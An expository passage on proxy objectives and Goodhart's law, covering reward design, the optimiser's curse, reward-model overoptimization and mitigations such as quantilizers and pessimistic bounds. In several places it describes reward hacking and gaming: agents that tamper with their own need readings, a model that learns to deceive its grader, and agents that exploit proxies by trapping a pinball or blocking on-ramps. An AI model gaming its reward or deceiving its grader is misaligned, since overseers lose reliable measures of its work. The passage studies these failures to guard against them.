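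Designers now automate much of this search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a robot whose reward combines closeness to an object, contact with it and the object's height. The designer judges this reward by how reliably the trained robot picks the object up. That test matters because an internal reward can also draw an agent away from its task. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention agents that become fixated on noisy television screens. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies rewards for reducing an internal need, such as hunger. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting need minus the final need, so the total is limited. On several tasks, agents that could alter the reading of their own need still learned to do so.

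An agent with the right aim may also fail to maximise U because something else influences its choices. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider owners who care about both profit and social impact but can measure profit far better. Tying a manager's pay to profit makes the manager act on private information about which investments will be profitable, but it also leads the manager to spend too much on profit. The owners can correct this by hiring someone who cares more about impact than they do. Suppose the owners want 50 per cent of the budget to go to impact on average, and the pay scheme shifts 20 per cent of the budget away from it. A manager who shares their preferences then spends 30 per cent on impact, while one who would prefer 70 per cent spends the 50 per cent the owners want. If the owners could observe how productive each activity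 was and control the budget, hiring a manager who cared more about impact than they do would only do harm.

### Is the act rational too?

Firm 1's manager loses 2.25 of profit by producing 6 units instead of 4.5, but the aim that leads to this choice is profitable to have. Philosophers disagree about whether such an act is rational.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is rational to have, and he applied this idea to promises. Suppose two people each promise to do something that lowers their own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If both keep their promises, each gains 2. If only one does, the other gains 3. But people can often tell who would break a promise, and they refuse to make agreements with them, so a trustworthy person gains 2 where an untrustworthy one gains nothing. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to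 be trustworthy, and therefore rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would bring a larger gain.

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that trustworthiness can be worth acquiring but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and may kill them all anyway to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and being insane is still the best state for him to be in. Gauthier's standard therefore implies that burning the manuscripts is rational too, but Parfit finds this very hard to believe, since burning them does only harm.

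Gauthier also argued, about nuclear deterrence, that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it must be rational to carry it out, because a rational policy can't require irrational actions. David Lewis had denied this, and Parfit sides with Lewis. The intention deters an attacker, and the retaliation itself adds nothing to the policy's success, so one can approve of the policy and still regard the act as an unwelcome side effect.

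Gauthier's view also has a problem with timing. Suppose two people live on an island, and one makes herself ignore all threats so that the other can't enslave her. The other then threatens, in a momentary lapse, to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse and die. He later required that she still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made her life go better. But if ignoring a threat had once saved her life, it would still be rational for her to refuse under this version. Parfit suggests requiring that the disposition benefit her now, which gives the sensible answer that she should hand over the coconut. But this requirement would also permit people to break a promise whenever they could do so secretly and no longer gained from being trustworthy, so Gauthier would lose the conclusion about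 morality that he wanted.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, raises a similar objection and proposes a way round it. Once the other person has acted, the best disposition is one that takes advantage of them, so a rational agent who still has the old preferences will switch to it. But the agent could change its preferences beforehand so that it wants to cooperate with people who have suitable preferences of their own. Cooperating then maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, by the new preferences. In the notation used here, adopting V maximises U and the later act maximises V, but the act needn't maximise U.

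On this account, producing 6 units is rational for a manager who has really come to value output as well as profit. The owners, who still want only profit, can agree with Parfit that 4.5 units would have been the better choice that day but have good reason to keep the contract.

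## How proxies come to overstate the target

The owners who paid their managers a bonus for output overstated profit on purpose. Most people who overstate the target do so by accident, because they leave out something hard to measure or weigh one good against another at the wrong rate. Even someone whose estimates are right on average will tend to overestimate the value of the option they choose, because they choose the one with the highest estimate.

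### Leaving something out

A proxy overstates the target if it leaves out a cost, as revenue does, and understates it if it leaves out a benefit, as contracted profit does.

The two omissions can still lead to the same mistake. Suppose the managers have a $16 million advertising budget, and spending $*a* million of it brings in $4√*a* million in revenue.

| Advertising (a), $m | Revenue (V), $m | Profit (U), $m | Budget kept, $m |
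|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Managers who maximise revenue spend the whole budget on advertising and make no profit, because revenue doesn't count the money the firm could have kept. We can say that they ignored the cost of advertising, or that they ignored the benefit of keeping the money.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. If the agent's optimisation settles on a single state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

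Suppose an attribute missing from the proxy were above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and use them to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the agent can't have been maximising it.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and the system passes through these states.

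| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As optimisation proceeds, the proxy V keeps rising, while the true utility U rises to its maximum and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimisation eventually reduced U whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

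This proxy never overstates U, because the attributes it leaves out are never negative. Maximising it therefore guarantees that U will be at least as high as the highest V. But the highest V is only 14.1, and the designers started with 16.

### When the omission does harm

Setting a feature to its minimum can maximise the true utility. Neth gives an example in which two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, and the true utility is U = x + 2y. An agent that maximises a proxy counting only y will set x to its minimum. This also maximises U, because a unit of y adds twice as much to U as a unit of x.

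Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which omissions always do harm. Their condition, compactness, is that for every level u, the states that the resources allow and whose utility is at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world then either requires more resources than are available or is bad. Diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each further increase in one attribute requires a larger sacrifice of the others.

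They prove that compactness holds exactly when every proxy with a missing attribute can do unlimited damage. For any utility level u, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. To see why compactness implies unlimited damage, suppose the agent considers only affordable states with utility of at least u. Compactness ensures that one of these states has the highest V among them. In that state, the agent can still lower a missing attribute and use the freed resources to raise V. The states with the highest V overall must therefore have utility below u.

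Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong, and illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is U = x + y, but the proxy is x alone because y, which represents beauty, is hard to measure. The best state has x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, so U is about 6.64. An agent maximising the proxy instead sets y to 0 and x to log₂ 19, which gives a U of about 4.25.

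Compactness is too weak to guarantee that the agent makes things worse. It holds here wherever the agent starts, but U falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts at x = y = 3 and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at x = y = 2. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero, and compactness doesn't depend on where that limit lies.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If we replace U with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1, the states keep their order and the agent makes the same mistake. But the condition fails because every feasible state now has utility above 0, including states with features as far below zero as we like.

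Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, is the condition described earlier that every best state has some missing feature above its minimum. It guarantees that the agent misses the best state, and it holds in this example because the best state has a beauty of 3.32. The second, Actual Balance, requires that some missing feature starts above its minimum and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then leave the agent worse off than doing nothing.

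Actual Balance holds starting from x = y = 3, because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails starting from x = y = 2. Whether it holds in practice depends on how much the missing features matter and how good things already are. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but probably no number of insignificant papers would be as good as what it produces now.

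These results describe where optimisation ends but don't estimate how long it takes. An agent that stops halfway may do a lot of good, as the recommender would have if it had stopped in its midway state.

Neth also uses regret to decide when a better proxy is worth the utility given up to find it. Maximising happiness alone has a regret of 2.40, so it would be worth giving up to 2.40 units of U to find and maximise the true utility instead.

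The proxy x never overstates U, because beauty is never negative. Adding 5 to x makes it always overstate U, because beauty never exceeds 4.25.

| Proxy | Compared with U | Choice (x, y) | Gap at choice | max V − max U | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Never above | 4.25, 0 | 0 | −2.40 | 2.40 |
| x + 5 | Always above | 4.25, 0 | 5 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Both proxies fail because beauty varies between 0 and 4.25 across the affordable states and neither proxy changes with it. The sign of the gap therefore doesn't explain the failure. If every affordable state had the same amount of beauty, leaving it out would do no harm.

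The theorem about minimised attributes also covers a proxy that is only correlated with the target. Suppose we care only about x but have the agent maximise y, because states with a lot of one have usually had a lot of the other. Under the same constraint, the agent raises y to 4.25 and lowers x to 0, the worst possible value. Both features need the same resources, so raising one as far as possible leaves nothing for the other, whatever their past correlation.

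### Counting everything at the wrong rates

A proxy can fail even if it includes everything that matters. Cross and colleagues study what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute that true utility rises with but may trade one attribute off against another at a different rate.

The main result, Theorem 6.1, concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Suppose the possible values of the attributes are bounded, and let η be any level below the highest attainable true utility U. Then some tradeoff proxy reliably leads its agent to a true utility of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

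A proxy that rises with every attribute must have its maximum on the frontier, because from any other state the agent could raise one attribute without lowering the rest. Conversely, every state on the frontier is the only maximiser of some such proxy. To show this, Cross and colleagues construct a surface that touches the attainable states only at the given state, then build a proxy that is constant on this surface and rises with every attribute.

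In the example of happiness and beauty, the frontier is the curve 2^x + 2^y = 20. Its worst states are its two ends, where U is 4.25. We can reach one of them just by giving happiness more weight.

| Proxy (V) | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | U | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2x + y | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 5x + y | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 20x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

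Every proxy in the table dominates U, since happiness is never negative. Each one also gives beauty its correct weight, yet the last leads the agent to give up beauty entirely. Where beauty reaches zero, a little more happiness takes 19 times as many resources as the same amount of beauty, so any weight on happiness above 19 leads to this outcome. Doubling the weight on happiness does much less harm, lowering U by only 0.17, because U changes little near its maximum.

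Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant run by an agent that cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. By the theorem, some proxy that values both still leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers.

The theorem doesn't show that such a proxy is likely, and it limits how bad the result can be. With happiness and beauty, the worst attainable state has neither, with a U of 0, but no tradeoff proxy leads there. A proxy can lead to the worst state only if that state lies on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural. Listing everything that matters therefore gives some protection, including against proxies with a spike at an arbitrary bad option.

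### Picking the luckiest estimate

The remaining source of overstatement is selection, which can make the chosen option's estimate too high even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and the agent has an estimate of each. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no option's estimate is too high on average. But the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With a hundred options it averages about 2.5. Smith and Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

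About half of the estimates are too low, so V doesn't dominate U here. But the chance that all ten are too low is only one in 1,024, so V almost always overstates the value of the option the agent picks. People who act on unbiased estimates should therefore expect to be disappointed by their choices, even good ones. In this example the agent loses nothing, since all the options are equally good.

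An agent can lose something if the options differ in value. If there are two options, worth 0 and 1, and the errors are as before, the agent picks the worse one 24 per cent of the time.

| Average over many such choices | Value |
|---|---|
| Estimate of the chosen option | 1.20 |
| True value of the chosen option | 0.76 |
| True value of the best option | 1.00 |

The gap at the chosen option averages 0.44. Regret makes up 0.24 of it, and the remaining 0.20 is how far the highest estimate exceeds the best true value.

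Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, work out how bad the curse can get when the errors aren't normally distributed. For ten options with independent errors of variance 1, they prove that the largest error averages at most 2.12. With normal errors, it averages 1.54, almost three quarters of that bound.

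They also measured the curse in a common task, choosing the best way to run a language model. They compared eight settings of one model, which differed in how random the answers were, whether the prompt included worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. They knew each setting's true accuracy on a large set of questions because they had already scored it on all of them. They then simulated choosing a setting from fewer graded answers, in two ways. In one, all eight settings answered the same 64 questions. In the other, each setting answered 8 questions of its own, for a total of 64.

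| Benchmark | Questions per setting | Reported best minus true best | Regret | Gap at chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8, separate | 18.87 | 2.54 | 21.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64, shared | 3.09 | 0.44 | 3.53 |
| MATH-500 | 8, separate | 13.71 | 1.39 | 15.10 |
| MATH-500 | 64, shared | 1.19 | 0.92 | 2.11 |
| GSM8K | 8, separate | 6.87 | 0.45 | 7.32 |
| GSM8K | 64, shared | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.57 |

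All values are percentage points of accuracy. Testing every setting on the same questions helps because each setting answers more of them, and because an easy set of questions tends to raise every score together. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, sharing the questions removed most of the overstatement but did not improve the choice of setting. In every row, most of the gap at the chosen setting was overstatement that did not make the choice worse.

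### Selecting again and again

The curse can build up when an agent repeats the selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection.

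The final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 questions when there were 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Two widely used programs for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by 26 and 7 points when they selected on 16 questions.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in runs where the researchers checked every candidate, only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Most of the candidates the loop chose from were therefore harmful.

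A loop like this can steadily reduce accuracy even though every change it accepts appears to be an improvement. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by one point, and each measured change has an independent error with a standard deviation of five points. With four rewrites and new test questions each round, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one rewrite appears to be an improvement. The loop then accepts a rewrite that lowers accuracy by one point. After ten rounds, accuracy has fallen by about nine points on average.

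Hu and Tang saw a decline of this kind in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in the larger study they had registered in advance. One possible reason is that their loops used the same test questions every round. If luck on those questions inflates a version's score, that version becomes harder to replace. The overstatement protects against harmful changes, but it may also block good ones. The experiments didn't isolate this effect.

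Using more test questions made the scores more accurate in all of these loops, but it did not always lead to better instructions. True gains grew with the number of test questions on a question-classification task but not on GSM8K.

### Even and uneven errors

An overstatement leaves the agent's choice unchanged if it is the same for every option in that choice, even if it differs from one choice to the next. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) considers a language model that grades several answers to a question so that a program can keep the best one. If this judge scores answers too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones, it does no harm, because the program only compares answers to the same question. But in the paper's example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90 and the judge gives all four the top mark. The program then has to pick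 at random, which gives an average quality of about 0.74. So a judge may look accurate when we compare its scores across many questions and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question.

The optimiser's curse produces uneven errors when options lead to different numbers of later choices. This affects Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions. The agent estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the highest estimate, usually discounted, among the actions available afterwards. If the estimates contain random errors, that highest estimate is too high on average.

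Suppose going left leads to ten further actions, all truly worth 0, and going right leads to one further action worth 0.5. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, and there is no immediate reward or discount. The estimate for going left averages 1.54 and the estimate for going right averages 0.5, so the agent usually goes left and loses 0.5. If going right also led to ten actions, each worth 0.5, its estimate would average 2.04. Both estimates would then be too high by 1.54, and the agent would usually go right, as it should. More experience reduces the errors, but an agent that learns from a fixed record can't try the left-hand actions again to correct its estimates.

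### Learned reward models

The most detailed measurements of proxy failure come from training language models. Developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In this case, V is the reward model's score and U is people's actual preferences.

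Asking people to judge enough answers to measure U would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then measured the gold score as they optimised for the proxy's score. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so they shifted each model's scores to give the original language model an average of 0.

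One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves the language model from its original behaviour with a quantity called KL divergence, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n for this method. Writing d for its square root, they found that the average gold score followed

U = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 148 answers. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training by reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

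Larger proxy models and more data improved the gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy could reach by choosing, from some number of answers, the one it rated highest.

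In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so no method can do better than choosing the best of those. If all of them are relevant to the prompt, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent. It grows slowly for the same reason that the highest of a hundred random errors is only about one unit higher than the highest of ten.

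The measured gains fitted the predicted pattern well. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M itself did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the results for this proxy don't settle which curve is right. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences. But the gold model is only a stand-in for people, so neither study measures how far reward models depart from human preferences.

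*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning for legal reasoning. The model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell almost from the start of training.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

After the full 476 steps, the trained model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower than the original model's. It got 141 examples wrong that the original had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

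In the first 45 steps, the model barely moved from its starting point by the usual measure of distance. Gao and colleagues warned that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially. The legal model's accuracy also didn't rise between the early tests before falling. Wahi cites work from 2025 that found four patterns as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself determine which pattern occurs.

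### Goodhart's law

People often summarise these failures as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four kinds in 2018.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy value also selects for error | The highest of ten noisy estimates |
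| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary options fails for extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a point, and the agent goes far beyond it |
| Causal | The proxy and the target share a cause, so raising the proxy doesn't raise the target | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
| Adversarial | The agent manipulates the proxy | A model learns how its grader works and deceives it |

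Gao and colleagues used this division to interpret their curves. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. This share is always positive, so regressional error of this type slows the growth of U but never makes U fall. Their gold scores did fall, so something else must have been at work. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy also fails to take account of something relevant.

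The causal kind can raise a score a lot without improving the work. Wahi describes a prompt change that imitated the wording of the expected explanations. It raised the model's score for matching those explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial kind, because they thought their models were too weak for it. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a proxy.

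## Using a proxy that may overstate

People often have to rely on a proxy that they know may overstate the true utility, U. They can still achieve high true utility if they don't simply maximise the proxy. The methods below give up some proxy value to protect against a large gap between the proxy and U, and each requires some knowledge of U.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for the case where V dominates U, meaning that V = U + c and the unknown c is never negative. Here c(x) is the amount by which V overstates U at option x.

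The method starts from a *base distribution* D, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a person, would choose each option. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the options by V and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of what a person might do. With q = 1, it samples from D itself, and as q approaches zero, it approaches maximising V among the options that have positive probability under D.

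Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof of Taylor's main result.

1. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each option it keeps by at most 1/q and never chooses the others. Its probability of choosing x, written Q(x), is therefore at most D(x)/q.
2. Since c(x) is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(x) preserves the inequality. Adding up over all options gives

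Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)c(x).

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's. If the base's expected cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected U is at least its expected V minus k/q.

Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, whose proxy values run from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1. The action with the highest proxy value does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the others do none, so an action drawn from this base distribution has an expected harm of 1 unit.

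| Agent | Actions it chooses among | Expected V | Expected cost | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1,000 | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| Maximiser (q = 0.001) | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The expected cost equals the bound in every row. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does much better than both the imitator and the maximiser, although it uses no information about which action is costly. Its designer needs to know only that V is never below the true utility and that the base's average cost is at most k.

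No other method gives a better guarantee from the same knowledge. If an agent chooses some option t times as often as the base does, and the whole hidden cost falls on that option, the agent's expected cost is t times the base's. To keep its expected cost to at most 10k in every case, the agent must therefore choose no option more than ten times as often as the base does. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected V by choosing the top-ranked options exactly ten times as often and never choosing the rest, as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does.

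This result counts against a common compromise, in which an agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of V and similarity to human behaviour. Carey points out that such an agent can settle on a single action, and that if the possible actions form a continuum, its losses then have no limit. In the example, all 1,000 actions are equally typical of a person, so the agent would take the one with the highest V and lose 1,000.

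### When the guarantee holds

Even if the proxy V is at least as high as the true utility function everywhere, maximising V isn't guaranteed to achieve any particular level of true utility. A quantilizer does have a guarantee, which depends on this condition. Carey works out which method has the best guarantee under other assumptions about V, in each case assuming that V overstates the utility of the base's behaviour by at most k on average.

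| Possible errors in V | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never too low; too high by any amount | Quantilizing |
| Too low by at most b; too high by any amount | Quantilizing, but with a weaker guarantee |
| Too low by any amount; too high by at most C | Maximising V or imitating the base, depending on k and C |
| Any amount in either direction | Imitating the base exactly |

In the second case, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1)b, or 9b when q is 0.1. V can understate some actions and overstate others, so a small average error for the base may conceal large overstatements. In the last case, even a slight departure from the base is risky, because the agent must take some action less often than the base does and another more often. The first may be far better than V indicates and the second far worse, by amounts that cancel out for the base but not for the agent.

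Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each. The quantilizers learned to imitate the attempts with the highest proxy scores.

- A car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward.
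- In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, which a player could run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true measure subtracted a penalty for this trick.

Agents that maximised the proxy did badly by the true measure on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the theorem, so there was no guarantee for hopping, where quantilizing worked best. The theorem also assumes a perfect quantilizer, whereas these programs learned from a limited sample and copied it imperfectly.

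### Choosing the fraction and the base

If q is too large, a quantilizer mostly picks mediocre options, and if q is too small, every option it keeps may have a high cost. Suppose that in the example the ten top-ranked actions each have a cost of 100, instead of one having a cost of 1,000. The base's expected cost is still 1, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 now incurs a cost of 100 every time. If every option with a high V has a high cost, no value of q helps, and the designer needs a different proxy. Everitt and colleagues, who study a similar agent, leave open how it could adjust its own threshold from experience.

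An agent could instead choose at random among the options whose V is within, say, 5 per cent of the maximum. This excludes mediocre options but gives up the limit on harm, because if only one option scores that high, the agent will always choose it. A designer can reduce this danger by setting a modest task with a capped score, such as making one paperclip with the tools at hand, so that many ordinary ways of doing the task score close to the maximum.

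The base distribution matters just as much. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, discusses the worry that an agent with a modest target might reach it by building a maximiser. If a person would do this with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This protection depends on how accurately the base distribution estimates what a person would do. But predicting people too well can also be a problem, because if a program is nearly certain what a person will do in each situation, the base distribution puts almost all its probability on one action and the quantilizer has hardly anything to choose from.

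MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten actions in a row, each of which a person takes a tenth of the time. A person who chooses independently each time has one chance in ten billion of causing it. But if each of those actions makes up the whole top tenth when ranked by V, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all ten and causes the disaster every time. It is only ten times as likely as a person to take each action, but over ten decisions that makes the disaster ten billion times as likely.

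One remedy is to limit the agent's behaviour as a whole. Suppose the hidden cost consists of a penalty for being in certain states, and a reference policy incurs an average penalty of at most k per step. If J_V(π) is also an average per step, the agent can choose the policy π that maximises

J_V(π) − k × (the largest ratio, over all states, of π's visits to the reference policy's visits).

This is π's guaranteed true return, because in the worst case the whole penalty falls on the state whose visits have increased most. If the reference policy spends 10 per cent of its time in that state and π spends 50 per cent, the average penalty may rise to 5k. A computer can find the best such policy efficiently, but only with an accurate model of the environment.

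### Is a quantilizer a maximiser in disguise?

A sceptic might object that a quantilizer is no safer than a maximiser that can use only short strategies. If each strategy is a computer program, and programs are sampled from the base distribution by choosing their bits at random, the best n-bit program has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. A quantilizer with q equal to that probability therefore does at least as well as that program, as measured by V.

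Conversely, a maximiser limited to slightly more than n bits of output does about as well as the quantilizer. A short program can generate a long list of random strategies and carry out any one of them. One of the first 2ⁿ or so is likely to be in the top 1/2ⁿ by V, and specifying which one takes about n bits. Anyone who doubts that limiting a maximiser's output would make it safe therefore seems to have the same reason to doubt a quantilizer.

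This argument shows that the two agents reach similar values of V, but the quantilizer's guarantee limits expected cost. A maximiser with a fixed set of short strategies always picks the same one, which may carry all of the hidden cost. Random choice prevents this. If an agent draws n options from the base and takes the one with the highest V, it can choose an option x only if it has drawn x, which happens with probability at most nD(x). Its expected cost is therefore at most n times the base's.

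With ten draws from the 1,000 actions, this agent has an expected V of 91.0 and an expected cost of 10.0. Its expected U is 81.0, a little below the quantilizer's 85.05. *Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But choosing the best of n samples is already a common way to use a reward model, and it has a cost limit of the same kind.

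### Lowering the proxy where it is unreliable

Another remedy is to replace V with a lower bound on U, since an agent that maximises a lower bound always gets at least the value it expects. Statistical methods can provide such a bound when the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and earlier players averaged 0.7 over 1,000 plays of machine A and 0.9 over four plays of machine B. The chance that an average of n payoffs exceeds the true mean by at least √(ln 100 / (2n)) is at most 1 per cent. Subtracting this margin gives 0.65 for A and 0.14 for B, so a pessimistic agent plays A. An optimistic agent would add the margin and play B, which makes sense only if it can learn from the result.

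If no average is wrong by more than its margin, the pessimistic agent's regret is at most twice the margin of the best option. The agent therefore needs good data only about the best option. An agent that picks the highest average needs good data about the other options too, because it is exposed to the optimiser's curse.

This method works only if the recorded payoffs are samples of U. If they come from a flawed proxy, the margins shrink as the record grows, but the proxy's error remains. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses this case by slowing an agent's learning wherever the proxy is likely to be far too high. The goal is to minimise the average gap between the proxy and U, in either direction, over the situations the agent visits. But an agent can keep this gap small without doing any good, by staying where the proxy is accurate and nothing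 useful happens.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* assumes that V and U have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy produces, not that V dominates U. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives as humans do. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation doesn't reflect it.

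Let g_V be the new policy's gain in average V over the reference policy, divided by V's standard deviation under the reference policy, and let g_U be the same for U. Laidlaw and his co-authors prove that

g_U ≥ (1/r) × [g_V − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

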